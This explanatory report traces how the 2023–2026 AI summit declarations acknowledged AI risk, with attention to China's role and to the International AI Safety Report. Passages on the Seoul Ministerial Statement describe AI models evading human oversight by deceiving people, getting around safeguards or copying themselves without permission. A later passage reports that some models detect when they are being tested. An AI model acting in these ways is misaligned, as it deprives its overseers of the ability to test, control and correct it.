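# Shared acknowledgements of AI risk in the summit declarations, 2023–2026

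## What is a confidence-building measure, and what do governments do when they sign a summit declaration?

Since November 2023, governments have held four international summits on artificial intelligence, first at Bletchley Park in England and then in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. At each one, a group of governments agreed on at least one joint text. In some of these texts, the governments state outright that advanced AI could do serious harm. The United States, China and the United Kingdom each endorsed several of the texts but not all of them.

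Confidence-building measures are steps, usually voluntary, that states take to reduce uncertainty about each other's capabilities or intentions and so lower the risk of conflict. Diplomats have used them since the Cold War, and a joint statement of danger by rival states looks a little like one. People who work on AI governance have borrowed the term. UNIDIR (2024), the UN's research institute for disarmament, found that different actors were using it frequently in several policy forums.

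### Confidence-building measures, from armies to AI models

In the summer of 2023, OpenAI's Geopolitics Team and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab at the University of California published the proceedings of a workshop on how confidence-building measures might apply to foundation models, the large models that developers train on vast amounts of data and can adapt to many tasks. The participants came from AI companies, governments, universities and civil society. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023), as the proceedings are titled, borrows a definition broad enough to cover most diplomacy: "measures that address, prevent, or resolve uncertainties among states". Such measures can be formal or informal. States can take them alone, in pairs or in larger groups, and private bodies can take them too.

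Confidence-building measures are meant to make states behave more predictably, so that their rivals have less to guess at. No government knows for certain what its rivals can do or mean to do, and a bad guess in a crisis can start a war that neither side wanted.

Cold War examples show how these measures work. An army massing for an exercise looks, from across the border, much like one about to invade. Advance notice of troop movements gives the neighbour a reason to read them as an exercise, and observers, if invited, can check that they are one. A direct line between capitals lets leaders ask about an ambiguous event before they respond. Shoker and colleagues also mention reports on weapons transfers, rules for rival navies that meet at sea, on-site monitoring, and the data exchanges under the Treaty on Conventional Forces in Europe.

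The treaty is an odd inclusion, because the same proceedings describe confidence-building measures as non-binding. In an older version of its guidance, the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) calls the measures "voluntary by definition", but it means only that governments commit to the ones they want to. A treaty can be voluntary in this sense, since a state chooses whether to join.

Shoker and colleagues sort the measures into four categories, which they say they drew from UNODA's list:

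- communication and coordination, such as hotlines and advance notice;
- observation and verification, such as inspections and observation flights;
- cooperation and integration, such as joint exercises;
- transparency, such as published reports on what a system can do.

The workshop borrowed loosely from the repository in UNODA's *Military confidence building measures*, which has five headings. It kept three, dropped "training and education" and "military constraint", and added transparency. Under military constraint, UNODA lists steps that limit what armed forces may do, such as caps on the size of exercises, demilitarised zones and covers on gun barrels. The workshop probably left this heading out deliberately, since, according to the proceedings, states rarely limit their own capabilities without a guarantee that their adversaries will do the same. None of the workshop's proposals would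 require a state to refrain from building a more capable model.

There are seven proposals in the introduction to the proceedings. (The abstract has six, because it counts red teaming and table-top exercises as one.)

| Proposal | What it would involve | A difficulty the participants saw |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotlines | Direct lines for asking who or what caused an incident | The other side may refuse the call |
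| Incident sharing | Reports of accidents and near misses, perhaps in a common database | Nobody has settled what counts as an incident, or why a state would report one |
| Model, transparency and system cards | Documents on a system's intended uses, limits and test results | Outsiders struggle to check them, and adversaries have reasons to exaggerate or under-report |
| Content provenance and watermarks | Records or hidden marks that trace AI-made material to its source | Forgers can remove the marks or add false ones |
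| Collaborative red teaming | Joint attempts to find a model's dangerous capabilities and weak points | Arms-export law restricts some of the information involved |
| Table-top exercises | Simulated crises that officials from several countries play through together | They are hard to organise where trust is low |
| Dataset and evaluation sharing | Common test material, for instance on requests that a model should refuse | It covers only dangers that someone has already found |

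An eighth idea, which appears only in the body of the proceedings, is that states could disclose how they test and approve AI systems, or simply name the officials who must approve the worrying ones.

Several of these proposals rest on a distinction between a model's performance and its safety. A company or government can publish how it stops a model from helping someone build a bomb without publishing how to build a better model. The participants also liked that confidence-building measures are flexible. A few parties can start small, revise or discard a measure as the technology changes, and turn what works into formal rules later. But private companies build most foundation models, so governments could not carry out many of these proposals alone. The proposals were a list of ideas, which doesn't show how many governments took up each one.

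The list does not include a joint statement of risk. The closest thing in the proceedings is a remark about hotlines. In February 2023, after a Chinese balloon had crossed the United States, the People's Liberation Army refused a hotline call from the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin. Shoker and colleagues suggest that hotlines may work only between parties who share common values about the risks of foundation models. That would make some agreement about danger a precondition for a measure, but not a measure itself. Even this is at odds with UNODA's older guidance, which includes the principle that confidence-building measures "do not necessarily require a shared assessment of a security situation".

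A confidence-building measure that consists only of a statement, with no exchange of information, inspection or limit on conduct, could be called a declaratory measure. It is an open question whether a statement alone counts as a confidence-building measure. The UN's talks on cyber security offer a partial precedent. The measures in UNIDIR's *Confidence-Building Measures* (2026) include directories of contact points, exchanges between national emergency response teams and, less demandingly, states voluntarily sharing their views of which infrastructure is critical. But a state that shares its view still gives the others specific information about itself.

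### The four summits

| Summit | Host | Dates | Joint texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park | United Kingdom | 1–2 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration |
| AI Seoul Summit | Republic of Korea, with the United Kingdom as co-chair | 21–22 May 2024 | Seoul Declaration, with a Statement of Intent on safety science as an annex (leaders, 21 May); Seoul Ministerial Statement (ministers, 22 May) |
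| AI Action Summit, Paris | France | 10–11 February 2025 | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | India | 16–20 February 2026 | AI Impact Summit Declaration |

The dates given for the New Delhi summit vary. The whole event ran from 16 to 20 February, according to Lokmat Times' *AI Impact Summit* (2026). On the website of the Indian embassy in Belgrade, the declaration's title includes the dates 18–19 February, but in the text the participants say they gathered on the 19th.

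The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) opens with a note that it covers only civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits". This is an important limit on any comparison with the Cold War, because the classic confidence-building measures are about armies and governments have not been discussing their weapons at the AI summits.

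### What it means to join a declaration

All four summits produced political texts, not treaties. The EU's member states vote before the Union endorses such a text, and the Council of the European Union's *End of written procedure* (2023) lists the Bletchley text under the heading "Approval of non-binding instruments". Its *Information to the Council and request for endorsement to sign* (2024) uses the same label for the Seoul texts, and its *End of written procedure* (2025) shortens the label to "NBI" for the Paris statement. The Bletchley procedure opened on 27 October 2023 and closed on 30 October, whereas a treaty normally needs domestic ratification, which can take years.

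A government can endorse a declaration without joining every initiative in it. When Italy voted for the Paris statement, it attached a note reserving the right to decide later whether to join one initiative, a platform for public-interest AI, because there were not yet enough details about it. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in the text of the New Delhi declaration published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026).

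None of the declarations creates a body to monitor what governments do afterwards or a penalty for doing nothing, and the series has no permanent secretariat that could do the monitoring. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025), a policy memo from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative just before the Paris meeting, describes the series as "an improvised sequence of summits" and proposes a small core team that would carry over from one host to the next. The memo also credits the informal series with keeping participants accountable through regular meetings, and points out that at Seoul governments got companies to promise risk-management frameworks in time for Paris. But this pressure lasts only as long as the next host chooses to apply it, and the memo warns that future hosts might have less expertise in AI safety than the early ones.

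"Signing" a summit declaration is mostly a figure of speech. The UK government's page for *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists names under the words "The countries represented were", with a note that "countries" includes international organisations, such as the European Union. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) says the countries attending "agreed to" the declaration. For the next summit, the introduction to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) refers to countries that "signed" and, a few lines later, to leaders who "agreed". India's list is of "endorsing" countries and organisations. "Signatory" is still the most convenient word for a government or body on one of these lists, as long as readers don't take it literally.

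Governments can also join a declaration late, with little formality. New Zealand joined the Bletchley Declaration on 23 October 2024, almost a year after the summit. The Embassy of India, Belgrade's copy of the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) has 89 names, while the ministry's list has 92. The additional three are Colombia, Costa Rica and Guatemala, which presumably joined after the embassy posted its copy.

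### Acknowledgements, principles and commitments

Much of the early declarations' discussion of danger concerns frontier AI. At Bletchley, governments used this term for highly capable general-purpose models that can perform a wide variety of tasks and that match or exceed the most advanced models of the day, together with narrow systems whose capabilities could do comparable harm. The threshold rises as models improve, so a model that was at the frontier in November 2023 has long since fallen behind it, and the declaration now applies to systems that nobody at Bletchley had seen. The term is also narrower than "foundation model", since many foundation models are far from the frontier.

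A government can make several kinds of statement about such systems, and people often confuse them. A risk acknowledgement is a passage in a joint text in which governments state that AI poses a named danger. The best-known example is from Bletchley: "There is potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm". This is a claim about the world and obliges nobody to do anything. The Seoul leaders' phrase "the broad range of risks from AI" hardly qualifies as an acknowledgement because it names no danger, and a government could agree to it with nothing worse in mind than biased hiring software.

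A statement of principle describes how AI ought to be. The first paragraph of the Bletchley Declaration, for example, affirms that AI "should be designed, developed, deployed, and used, in a manner that is safe". A government can believe this without believing that AI is especially dangerous, just as people can want lifts to be safe without thinking lifts are especially dangerous. So a text full of safety principles may contain no acknowledgement of risk.

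A commitment, in the strict sense, is a promise that a particular party will do a particular thing by a particular date, and it is the only one of these that a government can break. The declarations contain almost no such commitments. At Bletchley the governments "resolve" four times to do things, such as "intensify and sustain our cooperation" on frontier risks, but they set no date for any of them. The only future date is in the closing line, where they look forward to meeting again in 2024.

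The Seoul Ministerial Statement comes closest to a dated commitment. In it, ministers "plan" to work with companies and researchers to identify the thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without safeguards, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. This sets a task and a deadline, but a government that did no work on thresholds would have broken no promise, because it had only stated a plan and an ambition. The British press office described the statement less carefully in a release titled *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (UK government), which announced that 27 nations "commit to work together".

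## What did the Bletchley Declaration acknowledge in 2023, and what did China's signature mean?

The governments at Bletchley Park put almost everything they said about serious danger in the fourth paragraph of their declaration. In the third, they addressed the risks of ordinary AI and called fairness, privacy, bias and similar issues "critically important". So they didn't rank frontier risks above everyday ones, even though frontier risks were the reason for the summit. The UK government's summary records "a range of views as to which risks should be prioritised", and the signatories seem not to have resolved that disagreement.

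### The risk passage

In the text on the UK government's website, the signatories name two sources of "substantial risks" from frontier AI: intentional misuse of capable models to do harm, and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". An AI system is aligned if it pursues the goals its developers and users want it to, and a misaligned system could do harm that nobody asked for. The declaration's wording is broad enough to cover both a chatbot that ignores an instruction and a system that nobody can shut down. Britain's prime minister was blunter on the second day of the summit, when he said in *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (Sunak, 2023) that delegates had looked at evidence on everything up to "the most extreme risks of even losing control of AI completely".

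The signatories write that both problems arise partly because frontier capabilities "are not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict". They are admitting ignorance, presumably on behalf of the companies as well as the governments, and this helps explain why so much of the rest of the text is about research.

They are "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and about frontier systems making risks such as disinformation worse. They don't spell out what could go wrong in a laboratory or a computer network. Biological weapons don't come up, for example, so a reader has to infer that the worry is about a model helping somebody to make one. (Ministers at Seoul were more exact six months later, in a text that China did not join.)

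The sentence on "serious, even catastrophic, harm" adds that the harm may be "either deliberate or unintentional". The signatories therefore accepted that catastrophe could result from problems of control, without anyone intending it, as well as from misuse. But they gave no probability or date, and they didn't define "catastrophic". They also didn't adopt the stronger language that a group of Chinese and Western scientists had used that autumn at Ditchley Park. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4*, a newsletter by a Chinese AI safety organisation, the scientists wrote that AI may pose "an existential risk to humanity in the coming decades".

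At the end of the paragraph, the governments agree that it is "especially urgent" to deepen their understanding of the risks and of "actions to address them", which falls short of taking those actions.

### The qualifications and the agenda

The next paragraph contains most of the reservations. Countries "should consider the importance of a pro-innovation and proportionate governance and regulatory approach", and they may classify risks according to "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks", a phrase that appears again later in the text. "Where appropriate" and "as appropriate" occur five times in total, including once in the governments' resolution to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks, where the condition applies only to acting.

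The Declaration's agenda for frontier AI has two parts. In the first, governments will identify risks "of shared concern" and build a shared scientific understanding of them, which they will keep up to date as capabilities increase. In the second, they will build "respective risk-based policies", collaborating as appropriate while recognising that their approaches may differ. A government that already had AI rules, as China did, could therefore sign without changing them, and a government that wanted no rules could sign without adopting any.

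The Bletchley Declaration sets slightly firmer expectations for companies. It says those developing "unusually powerful and potentially harmful" systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including through testing. However, the signatories only "encourage" them to be transparent about their plans.

People at the summit discussed much stronger measures. The chair's summary mentions suggestions that developers might have to prove a model safe before deploying it, that governments might test models early in training, and that AI in critical infrastructure should have "an infallible off-switch". Several participants thought that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal footing. The declaration contains none of these ideas, but the participants agreed to return to them at later summits.

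### Who joined

The declaration lists 28 countries and the European Union. Ten of those countries and the EU also took part in a narrower statement on safety testing on the second day of the summit.

| Region | In the Bletchley Declaration | Also in the statement on safety testing |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Kenya, Nigeria, Rwanda | None |
| Americas | Brazil, Canada, Chile, United States | Canada, United States |
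| Asia and the Pacific | Australia, China, India, Indonesia, Japan, the Philippines, Republic of Korea, Singapore | Australia, Japan, Republic of Korea, Singapore |
| Europe | France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland, Ukraine, United Kingdom; European Union | France, Germany, Italy, United Kingdom; European Union |
| Middle East | Israel, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye, United Arab Emirates | None |

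A minister told the British parliament a week later that these governments represented most of the world's population and economy, according to UK Parliament's *Update on the AI Safety Summit* (2023). That is fair, since the list includes China, India, the United States and the EU, but most of the world's governments are missing from it, including Russia's and nearly all of Africa's. Hall and Ray (2023), in *Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks*, praised the summit for including low- and middle-income countries, but thought that the non-governmental guest list leaned too heavily on European and American institutions, many with funding from large technology companies. Some guests learned of their invitations a month or less before the summit, when a British visa took three weeks on average.

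New Zealand joined the declaration in October 2024, bringing the number of countries to 29. According to the update log of the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) page, New Zealand was added "as a signatory" only on 13 February 2025, so the official list was out of date for almost four months.

### The argument over inviting China

China's place on the list was in doubt until the last few days. Britain first suggested it would invite only "like-minded" governments, according to Air Street Press, an investor's blog that opposed inviting China. The blog also cites reports that the EU, the United States and Japan objected when Britain changed its mind. The British chancellor, Jeremy Hunt, then publicly offered a compromise, telling POLITICO, "We're not going to invite China to every single part of the summit" (*U.K. Chancellor Jeremy Hunt defends China’s invitation to AI summit*).

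LBC's *China invited to Sunak’s AI summit despite Westminster spy row* (2023) reported the invitation on 19 September, after British police had arrested a parliamentary researcher under the Official Secrets Act. Liz Truss, Sunak's predecessor, wrote to him that she was "deeply disturbed" and that he should withdraw the invitation. In the letter, which The Independent quoted, she said "no reasonable person" would expect China to keep to whatever the summit agreed.

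Truss's objection was weaker because the summit was not going to agree on anything that a country could break. Sunak answered that there could be "no serious strategy for AI" without at least trying to engage all of the leading AI powers. Chatham House's *Balancing China’s role in the UK’s AI agenda* (2023) adds more practical reasons. Britain wanted to lead on AI regulation, China already had detailed rules for new technologies, and a British-led research body that included China would differ from the existing transatlantic and European ones. However, British policy described China as an "epoch-defining and systemic challenge", and the government had kept Huawei out of the country's 5G network.

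On 26 October, the deputy prime minister, Oliver Dowden, confirmed that China had accepted its invitation, but according to LBC's *China has accepted UK invite to AI summit, says Dowden* (2023), he added that ministers would wait and see who came. On 30 October, two days before the summit opened, Chatham House still thought China might be keeping open the option of a late withdrawal, and the United States had just given China a reason to withdraw.

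### China's own initiative

On 17 October, the US Department of Commerce tightened its controls on sales of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China. The next day, President Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum in Beijing. China sent the initiative to the UN secretary-general nine days before the summit, with the *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (United Nations, 2023). The initiative covers so many topics that China was probably preparing it well before 17 October. The new controls updated rules from a year earlier, so China's complaint about them wasn't new.

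Parts of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, would have fitted easily into the Bletchley text. The initiative asks developers to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", calls for countries to cooperate against misuse by terrorists and organised criminals, and favours a system for testing AI according to its level of risk.

Other parts are about power. They say all countries should have "equal rights to develop and use AI", and that China opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to hold others back. China also opposes disrupting the AI supply chain through "unilateral coercive measures", which almost certainly refers to American export controls. It wants developing countries to have more say, AI technologies to be available on open-source terms, and UN discussions to lead to an international institution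 to govern AI.

The Bletchley Declaration contains none of the complaints about export controls or exclusive groups. It does contain some language China would have liked, such as support for helping developing countries build AI capacity and several references to working through "existing international fora". But many other signatories would have wanted these too, and there is no public drafting history to show who asked for what.

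### What the Chinese delegation said

Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, represented China. He spoke in the opening session on 1 November, on the same stage as the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo. News outlets emphasized different parts of his speech. Hong Kong's RTHK ran the headline *Humans must control AI, minister tells global summit* (2023). Reuters' *China, US and EU agree to work together on artificial intelligence safety* (2023) highlighted Wu's offer to help build an international "governance framework", as did *AI in spotlight as UK summit gets underway* (Gale and Xing, 2023) in the state newspaper China Daily.

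In *Why China's Involvement in the U.K. AI Safety Summit Was So Significant*, Henshall (2023) reports that Bill Drexel of the Center for a New American Security, a military affairs think tank, noticed two other passages in Wu's remarks. Wu defended the open release of AI models, which benefits China and had begun to worry some Western experts. He also said that "all nations have the right to develop and use artificial intelligence technology", which Drexel took as a reference to the chip controls.

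*China calls for AI safety cooperation at summit* (2023), a report from Bletchley Park by the state news agency Xinhua, describes the Chinese delegation promoting Xi's initiative. The delegation calls for "an international mechanism with universal participation", a greater role for developing countries, and equal attention to development and security. The report doesn't mention the declaration, but this may only reflect deadlines, since it is dated 1 November, the day the signatories published the declaration. Still, a Chinese reader who relied on the report would have learned that China had taken its own plan to Britain, but not that it had agreed that AI could cause catastrophic harm.

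### The second day

On 2 November, Sunak chaired a meeting of what Britain called "a small group of like-minded senior representatives". The meeting produced the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a chair's statement in the name of ten countries, the EU and ten businesses, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. None of the businesses was Chinese, although Concordia AI reports that Alibaba and Tencent attended the summit.

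The statement is more practical than the declaration. Governments recognise that they have an "increasing role" in seeing that outsiders evaluate frontier models developed in their countries, both before and after deployment. The tests should cover dangers to national security and public safety. Governments plan to invest in their own testing capacity, develop common methods, and share results with other countries where a model will be used, if they can do so securely. Britain announced its AI Safety Institute as its contribution.

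The statement is weaker than Sunak and the chair's summary suggest. Sunak called it a "landmark agreement", and the summary says countries agreed to "state-led testing of the next generation of models before they are released". But no company promises in the statement to submit a particular model or to hold one back if it fails, and the governments mostly "plan" to do things. Still, it covers specific work by specific institutions, which the declaration does not.

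It is unclear whether China was shut out or declined to join. Reuters' *China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting* (2023) reports that China's ministry said on 3 November that Wu had attended the second day's ministerial meeting, although Britain had not listed him and he was in neither the handshakes nor the group photograph. The ministry wouldn't say why China had not agreed to the proposal on testing, which suggests that China had been asked to agree. However, Dowden had said on 1 November that some sessions were for like-minded countries and "it might not be appropriate for China to join". An opinion article in the South China Morning Post says Chinese officials attended both days but were not invited to a public meeting on safety and security risks. Reuters also suggests that the reason may simply have been protocol, since Wu was junior to the others there.

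Both sides had a reason to keep China out of the statement, whichever side made the decision. The participating governments were to work with others that had "aligned interests" on testing models for national security risks, and most of the companies were American. Western officials are unlikely to have wanted to share the results with Beijing. To China, the arrangement must have looked much like the exclusive groups that Xi's initiative opposed. *UK inviting China to AI summit shows Beijing's indispensable significance*, an article in the state tabloid Global Times, had already quoted a Chinese analyst complaining about a "small circle" of core American allies.

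### Why China signed

Hall and Ray say the declaration shows that "countries across the ideological spectrum are worried" about harm from AI. Concordia AI is slightly more cautious, treating China's signature as evidence of an appetite in China to engage with other countries on AI.

Some independent evidence points to worry in China. Xi's initiative, which China launched before a very different audience, also covers misuse and human control. In October 2023, four prominent Chinese experts, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao, joined 20 others in writing an article that warned of an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Drexel told Henshall that the article had surprised some observers, since people voice such concerns less often in China than in the West. He said the Chinese authorities don't usually welcome petitions and demands, and that he wouldn't be surprised if the authors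 had cleared it with officials first. China's new rules for ethics reviews also required outside experts to examine some highly autonomous systems before development.

But other evidence from the same month points to different priorities. On 11 October, a Chinese standards committee released draft security requirements for generative AI. The draft listed 31 items in five categories, including discrimination, breaches of commercial rules and content that violates "socialist core values". Concordia AI notes that the draft did not focus on frontier risks.

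The declaration's wording is a better test of what China's signature meant than the speeches, because it can be compared with what China was already saying. Xi's initiative, published two weeks earlier, mentions "unpredictable risks" from AI, but it doesn't mention catastrophic harm or single out cybersecurity and biotechnology as areas of particular danger. The Bletchley Declaration does both. By signing it, China accepted a stronger description of the danger than its own, which is probably the best argument that the signature meant something.

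It is easier to show that China wanted a say in international AI rules, because Chinese officials more or less said so. Xinhua's *China launches initiative to address universal concerns over AI development* (2023) quotes a foreign ministry spokesperson as saying that the initiative "drew up blueprints for relevant international discussions and rule-making". Wu promoted it in his speech, and the British chair's summary lists it among the world's AI initiatives. Attending also allowed China to argue against export controls in front of the United States, which had imposed them. Drexel suggested to Henshall that safety talks might also give China time to develop its own AI, and that if China's leaders came to think they couldn't keep up with the United States, they might favour strict international rules to slow the Americans down.

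China's signature may have been only a gesture, since the declaration did not commit it to any policy. Hall and Ray suspect that "nebulous long-term risks" may be easier for 27 countries (a count that probably leaves out the host) to agree on than present-day disputes such as those about election disinformation. Sihao Huang, a researcher at Oxford, told Henshall that China's use of AI for surveillance fits poorly with the values in many international agreements it signs. But signing required little of other countries too. The United States signed the same text two weeks after tightening its chip controls, and did not loosen them as a result.

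A government can worry about AI, want influence over the rules and like the fact that signing requires no concessions, all at the same time. The second day might have helped tell these motives apart, since joint testing would have required some concessions from China, but nobody knows whether China had a real chance to join. The signature shows that Beijing was willing to agree in public, alongside Washington, that AI could do catastrophic harm. It is much weaker evidence about what Beijing would give up to prevent that harm.

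Experts disagreed about how far even this would go. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compared AI to nuclear non-proliferation, on which Washington and Moscow cooperated in the 1960s without having good relations. Drexel replied that American diplomats find such cooperation hard with China because, in their experience, it subordinates common problems such as climate change to its wider rivalry with the United States. Cuéllar (2023) wrote in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy* that British officials had "engineered a major diplomatic breakthrough". A commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2024), the American think tank that had also published Cuéllar, called the invitation to China "politically challenging but ultimately correct".

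### The scientific report

The whole group, including China, agreed on only one lasting product, a scientific report. Sunak had proposed it the week before the summit, on the model of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, and announced on 2 November that "every country has committed to nominate experts". Britain commissioned Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, to lead it. The report put the first half of the Bletchley agenda into practice by providing a shared account of the risks, without committing countries to a shared policy.

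The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), published in May 2024, lists Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences on its advisory panel. Zeng was still on the panel for the first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), published in January 2025. According to that edition, the governments of 30 countries had nominated panel members, as had the UN, the EU and the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Two shorter updates, on capabilities in October 2025 and on safeguards in November, also gave the number of countries as 30.

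The second full edition of the International AI Safety Report, published on 3 February 2026, lists 29 countries (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). They include China and every other Bletchley country except the United States, plus Mexico and New Zealand. The 2025 edition had named the US Department of Commerce, but Bengio confirmed that the United States had declined to back the new one after commenting on earlier drafts. It isn't clear whether the US government objected to the content or was withdrawing from international agreements in general. The change is easy to miss because the press release, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026), refers to nominees from "more than 30 countries and international organisations", a total that is correct if it includes three organisations as well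 as the 29 countries.

China's nomination of an expert to the panel doesn't amount to an endorsement of the report's findings. The panel gives "technical feedback only", the independent writing team has full control of the content, and the report carries a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it. American experts contributed despite their government's absence. Researchers from Stanford and MIT helped to write the report, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft were among the reviewers. Chinese scientists also contribute beyond the official nominee, and Yao and his Tsinghua colleague Ya-Qin Zhang are among the senior advisers. Britain provides much of the secretariat through its AI Security Institute.

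The 2026 edition is closer to the Bletchley risk passage than the 2025 one was. It drops subjects such as bias, privacy and copyright to concentrate on "emerging risks" at the frontier, and cites the declaration when explaining this focus. It also draws on more evidence than governments had in 2023. Cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control each have their own section. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. There is also evidence that criminals and state-linked groups have used AI in real cyberattacks. Some models can now detect when they are being tested, which makes it harder to find dangerous capabilities before release.

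The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a larger body that Bengio co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa, now partly covers the subjects they dropped. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) describes the panel's first findings, from 1 July 2026, which range from economics and human rights to child safety. Bengio said at the release that science cannot currently guarantee that AI "will not cause catastrophic harm". China had asked in 2023 for the UN to take the lead on AI, but it wanted an institution to govern the technology, and the panel only assesses it.

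## Why did China not join the Seoul statements, which named the risks more exactly?

Governments adopted two political texts at the Seoul summit in May 2024. China did not join the first, the Seoul Declaration, because it was not invited to the online leaders' meeting on 21 May that produced it. Ten countries and the EU endorsed that declaration. The second, the Seoul Ministerial Statement, came out of a meeting in Seoul the next day. A Chinese delegation attended, but China was not among the 27 countries that endorsed the statement along with the EU. China's absence from the ministerial statement matters more for a history of risk acknowledgements, because only the ministers named particular dangers.

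### The leaders' text

The ten countries in the Seoul Declaration are the same ten that joined the statement on safety testing on the second day at Bletchley. The overlap was deliberate. According to Michigan Public (2024), the hosts invited the leaders of the G7, a group of wealthy democracies, plus Australia and Singapore. In the annex on safety science, the leaders cite the Bletchley testing statement by name before setting out their ambition for an international network, which grew into the network of AI safety institutes. So the Seoul Declaration has more in common with the small meeting of like-minded countries at Bletchley than with the declaration that China signed there.

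The leaders had also widened the agenda. In their declaration, they called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals", and Wang Yun-jong, a South Korean national security official, told reporters that participants would discuss AI's "positive aspects" as well as its risks. CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*, a briefing from a Washington think tank, sees some merit in the complaint that the extra topics diluted what had made Bletchley unusual. But the ministers had to cover the same three topics, and they still described the dangers more exactly than anyone had at Bletchley.

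### What the ministers called severe

South Korean officials had hoped to define the risks more exactly. Two days before the ministers met, a senior presidential official predicted "noticeable progress" in doing so, according to The Korea Times' *AI Seoul Summit to explore ideas on safety, innovation, inclusivity* (2024). The newspaper attributed the vagueness at Bletchley to the early stage of discussions and countries' differing views.

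The relevant passage is paragraphs 1.2 to 1.4 of the Ministerial Statement, which the Australian government published in full. In paragraph 1.2, ministers recognise governments' "increasing role in promoting credible external evaluations" of frontier models developed in their countries that could pose severe risks. The wording is close to that of the Bletchley testing statement, so 27 countries now supported an idea that ten had accepted in November.

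Ministers also accept a role in setting up frameworks to manage frontier risks, but only for models that are "commercially or publicly available". That sentence does not cover models that a company uses only in-house, even though some of the dangers in paragraph 1.4 could arise before release.

In paragraph 1.3, ministers recognise that severe risks could come from a model able to "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, or the means of delivering them. Ministers thus specify who would do the harm (terrorists, say, rather than armies) and with what. The word "meaningfully" also sets a rough standard, which a model that only repeats what is in any textbook presumably wouldn't meet, although ministers don't say how much help is too much. They connect the danger to existing law, including the conventions that ban chemical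 and biological weapons and UN Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires states to keep such weapons away from non-state actors.

Paragraph 1.4 is about control, where the danger is a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". A capability is something a model can do, and a propensity is something it tends to do. They require different tests, because a model might be able to deceive its testers but rarely try, or might try often and fail. Ministers say a model might evade oversight by getting around safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, or engaging in "autonomous replication and adaptation" without human permission. Safety researchers use this last phrase for a model that copies itself onto other computers, obtains what it needs to keep running and adjusts to changing conditions.

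| | Bletchley Declaration | Seoul Ministerial Statement |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Special concern about biotechnology, with no weapon named | Help for non-state actors with chemical or biological weapons |
| Control | "Unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | Evasion of human oversight, with examples |
| Cybersecurity | Special concern | No mention |
| Disinformation | A risk that frontier AI may make worse | No mention |
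| Scale of harm | "Serious, even catastrophic" | "Severe", without a definition |
| Next step on frontier risks | Shared understanding, separate national policies | Proposals on thresholds, ideally before the Paris summit |

The Seoul wording is more exact than Bletchley's, but it isn't stronger or broader. It omits the word "catastrophic" and, oddly, cybersecurity, which was one of only two fields that governments had singled out six months earlier. Ministers also say throughout that severe risks "could" arise, which is compatible with thinking that they probably won't.

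The main advantage of the new wording is that evaluators can test for the risks it names. They can check whether a model helps a novice more than a search engine would, or whether it can copy itself to another machine. The earlier phrase "unintended issues of control" is too vague to test. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* said the statement "lacked specificity". That criticism is unfair to the description of the dangers, but it does apply to the rest of the statement, in which ministers said very little about what any particular government would do.

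### Who attended and who endorsed

Several accounts of the summit confuse attendance with endorsement. The British government's list of participants, *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), includes 20 governments. *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji's participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists 19 for the ministers' session. The difference is Italy, which presumably took part only in the leaders' meeting. China is on both lists and is the only government on either that did not endorse the Ministerial Statement.

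| Government | In the Bletchley Declaration | Listed as attending at Seoul | In the Ministerial Statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Yes | Yes | No |
| Brazil, Ireland | Yes | No | No |
| Chile, Indonesia, Israel, Kenya, the Netherlands, Nigeria | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mexico | No | No | Yes |
| New Zealand | Not until October 2024 | No | Yes |
| The other 19 countries | Yes | Yes | Yes |

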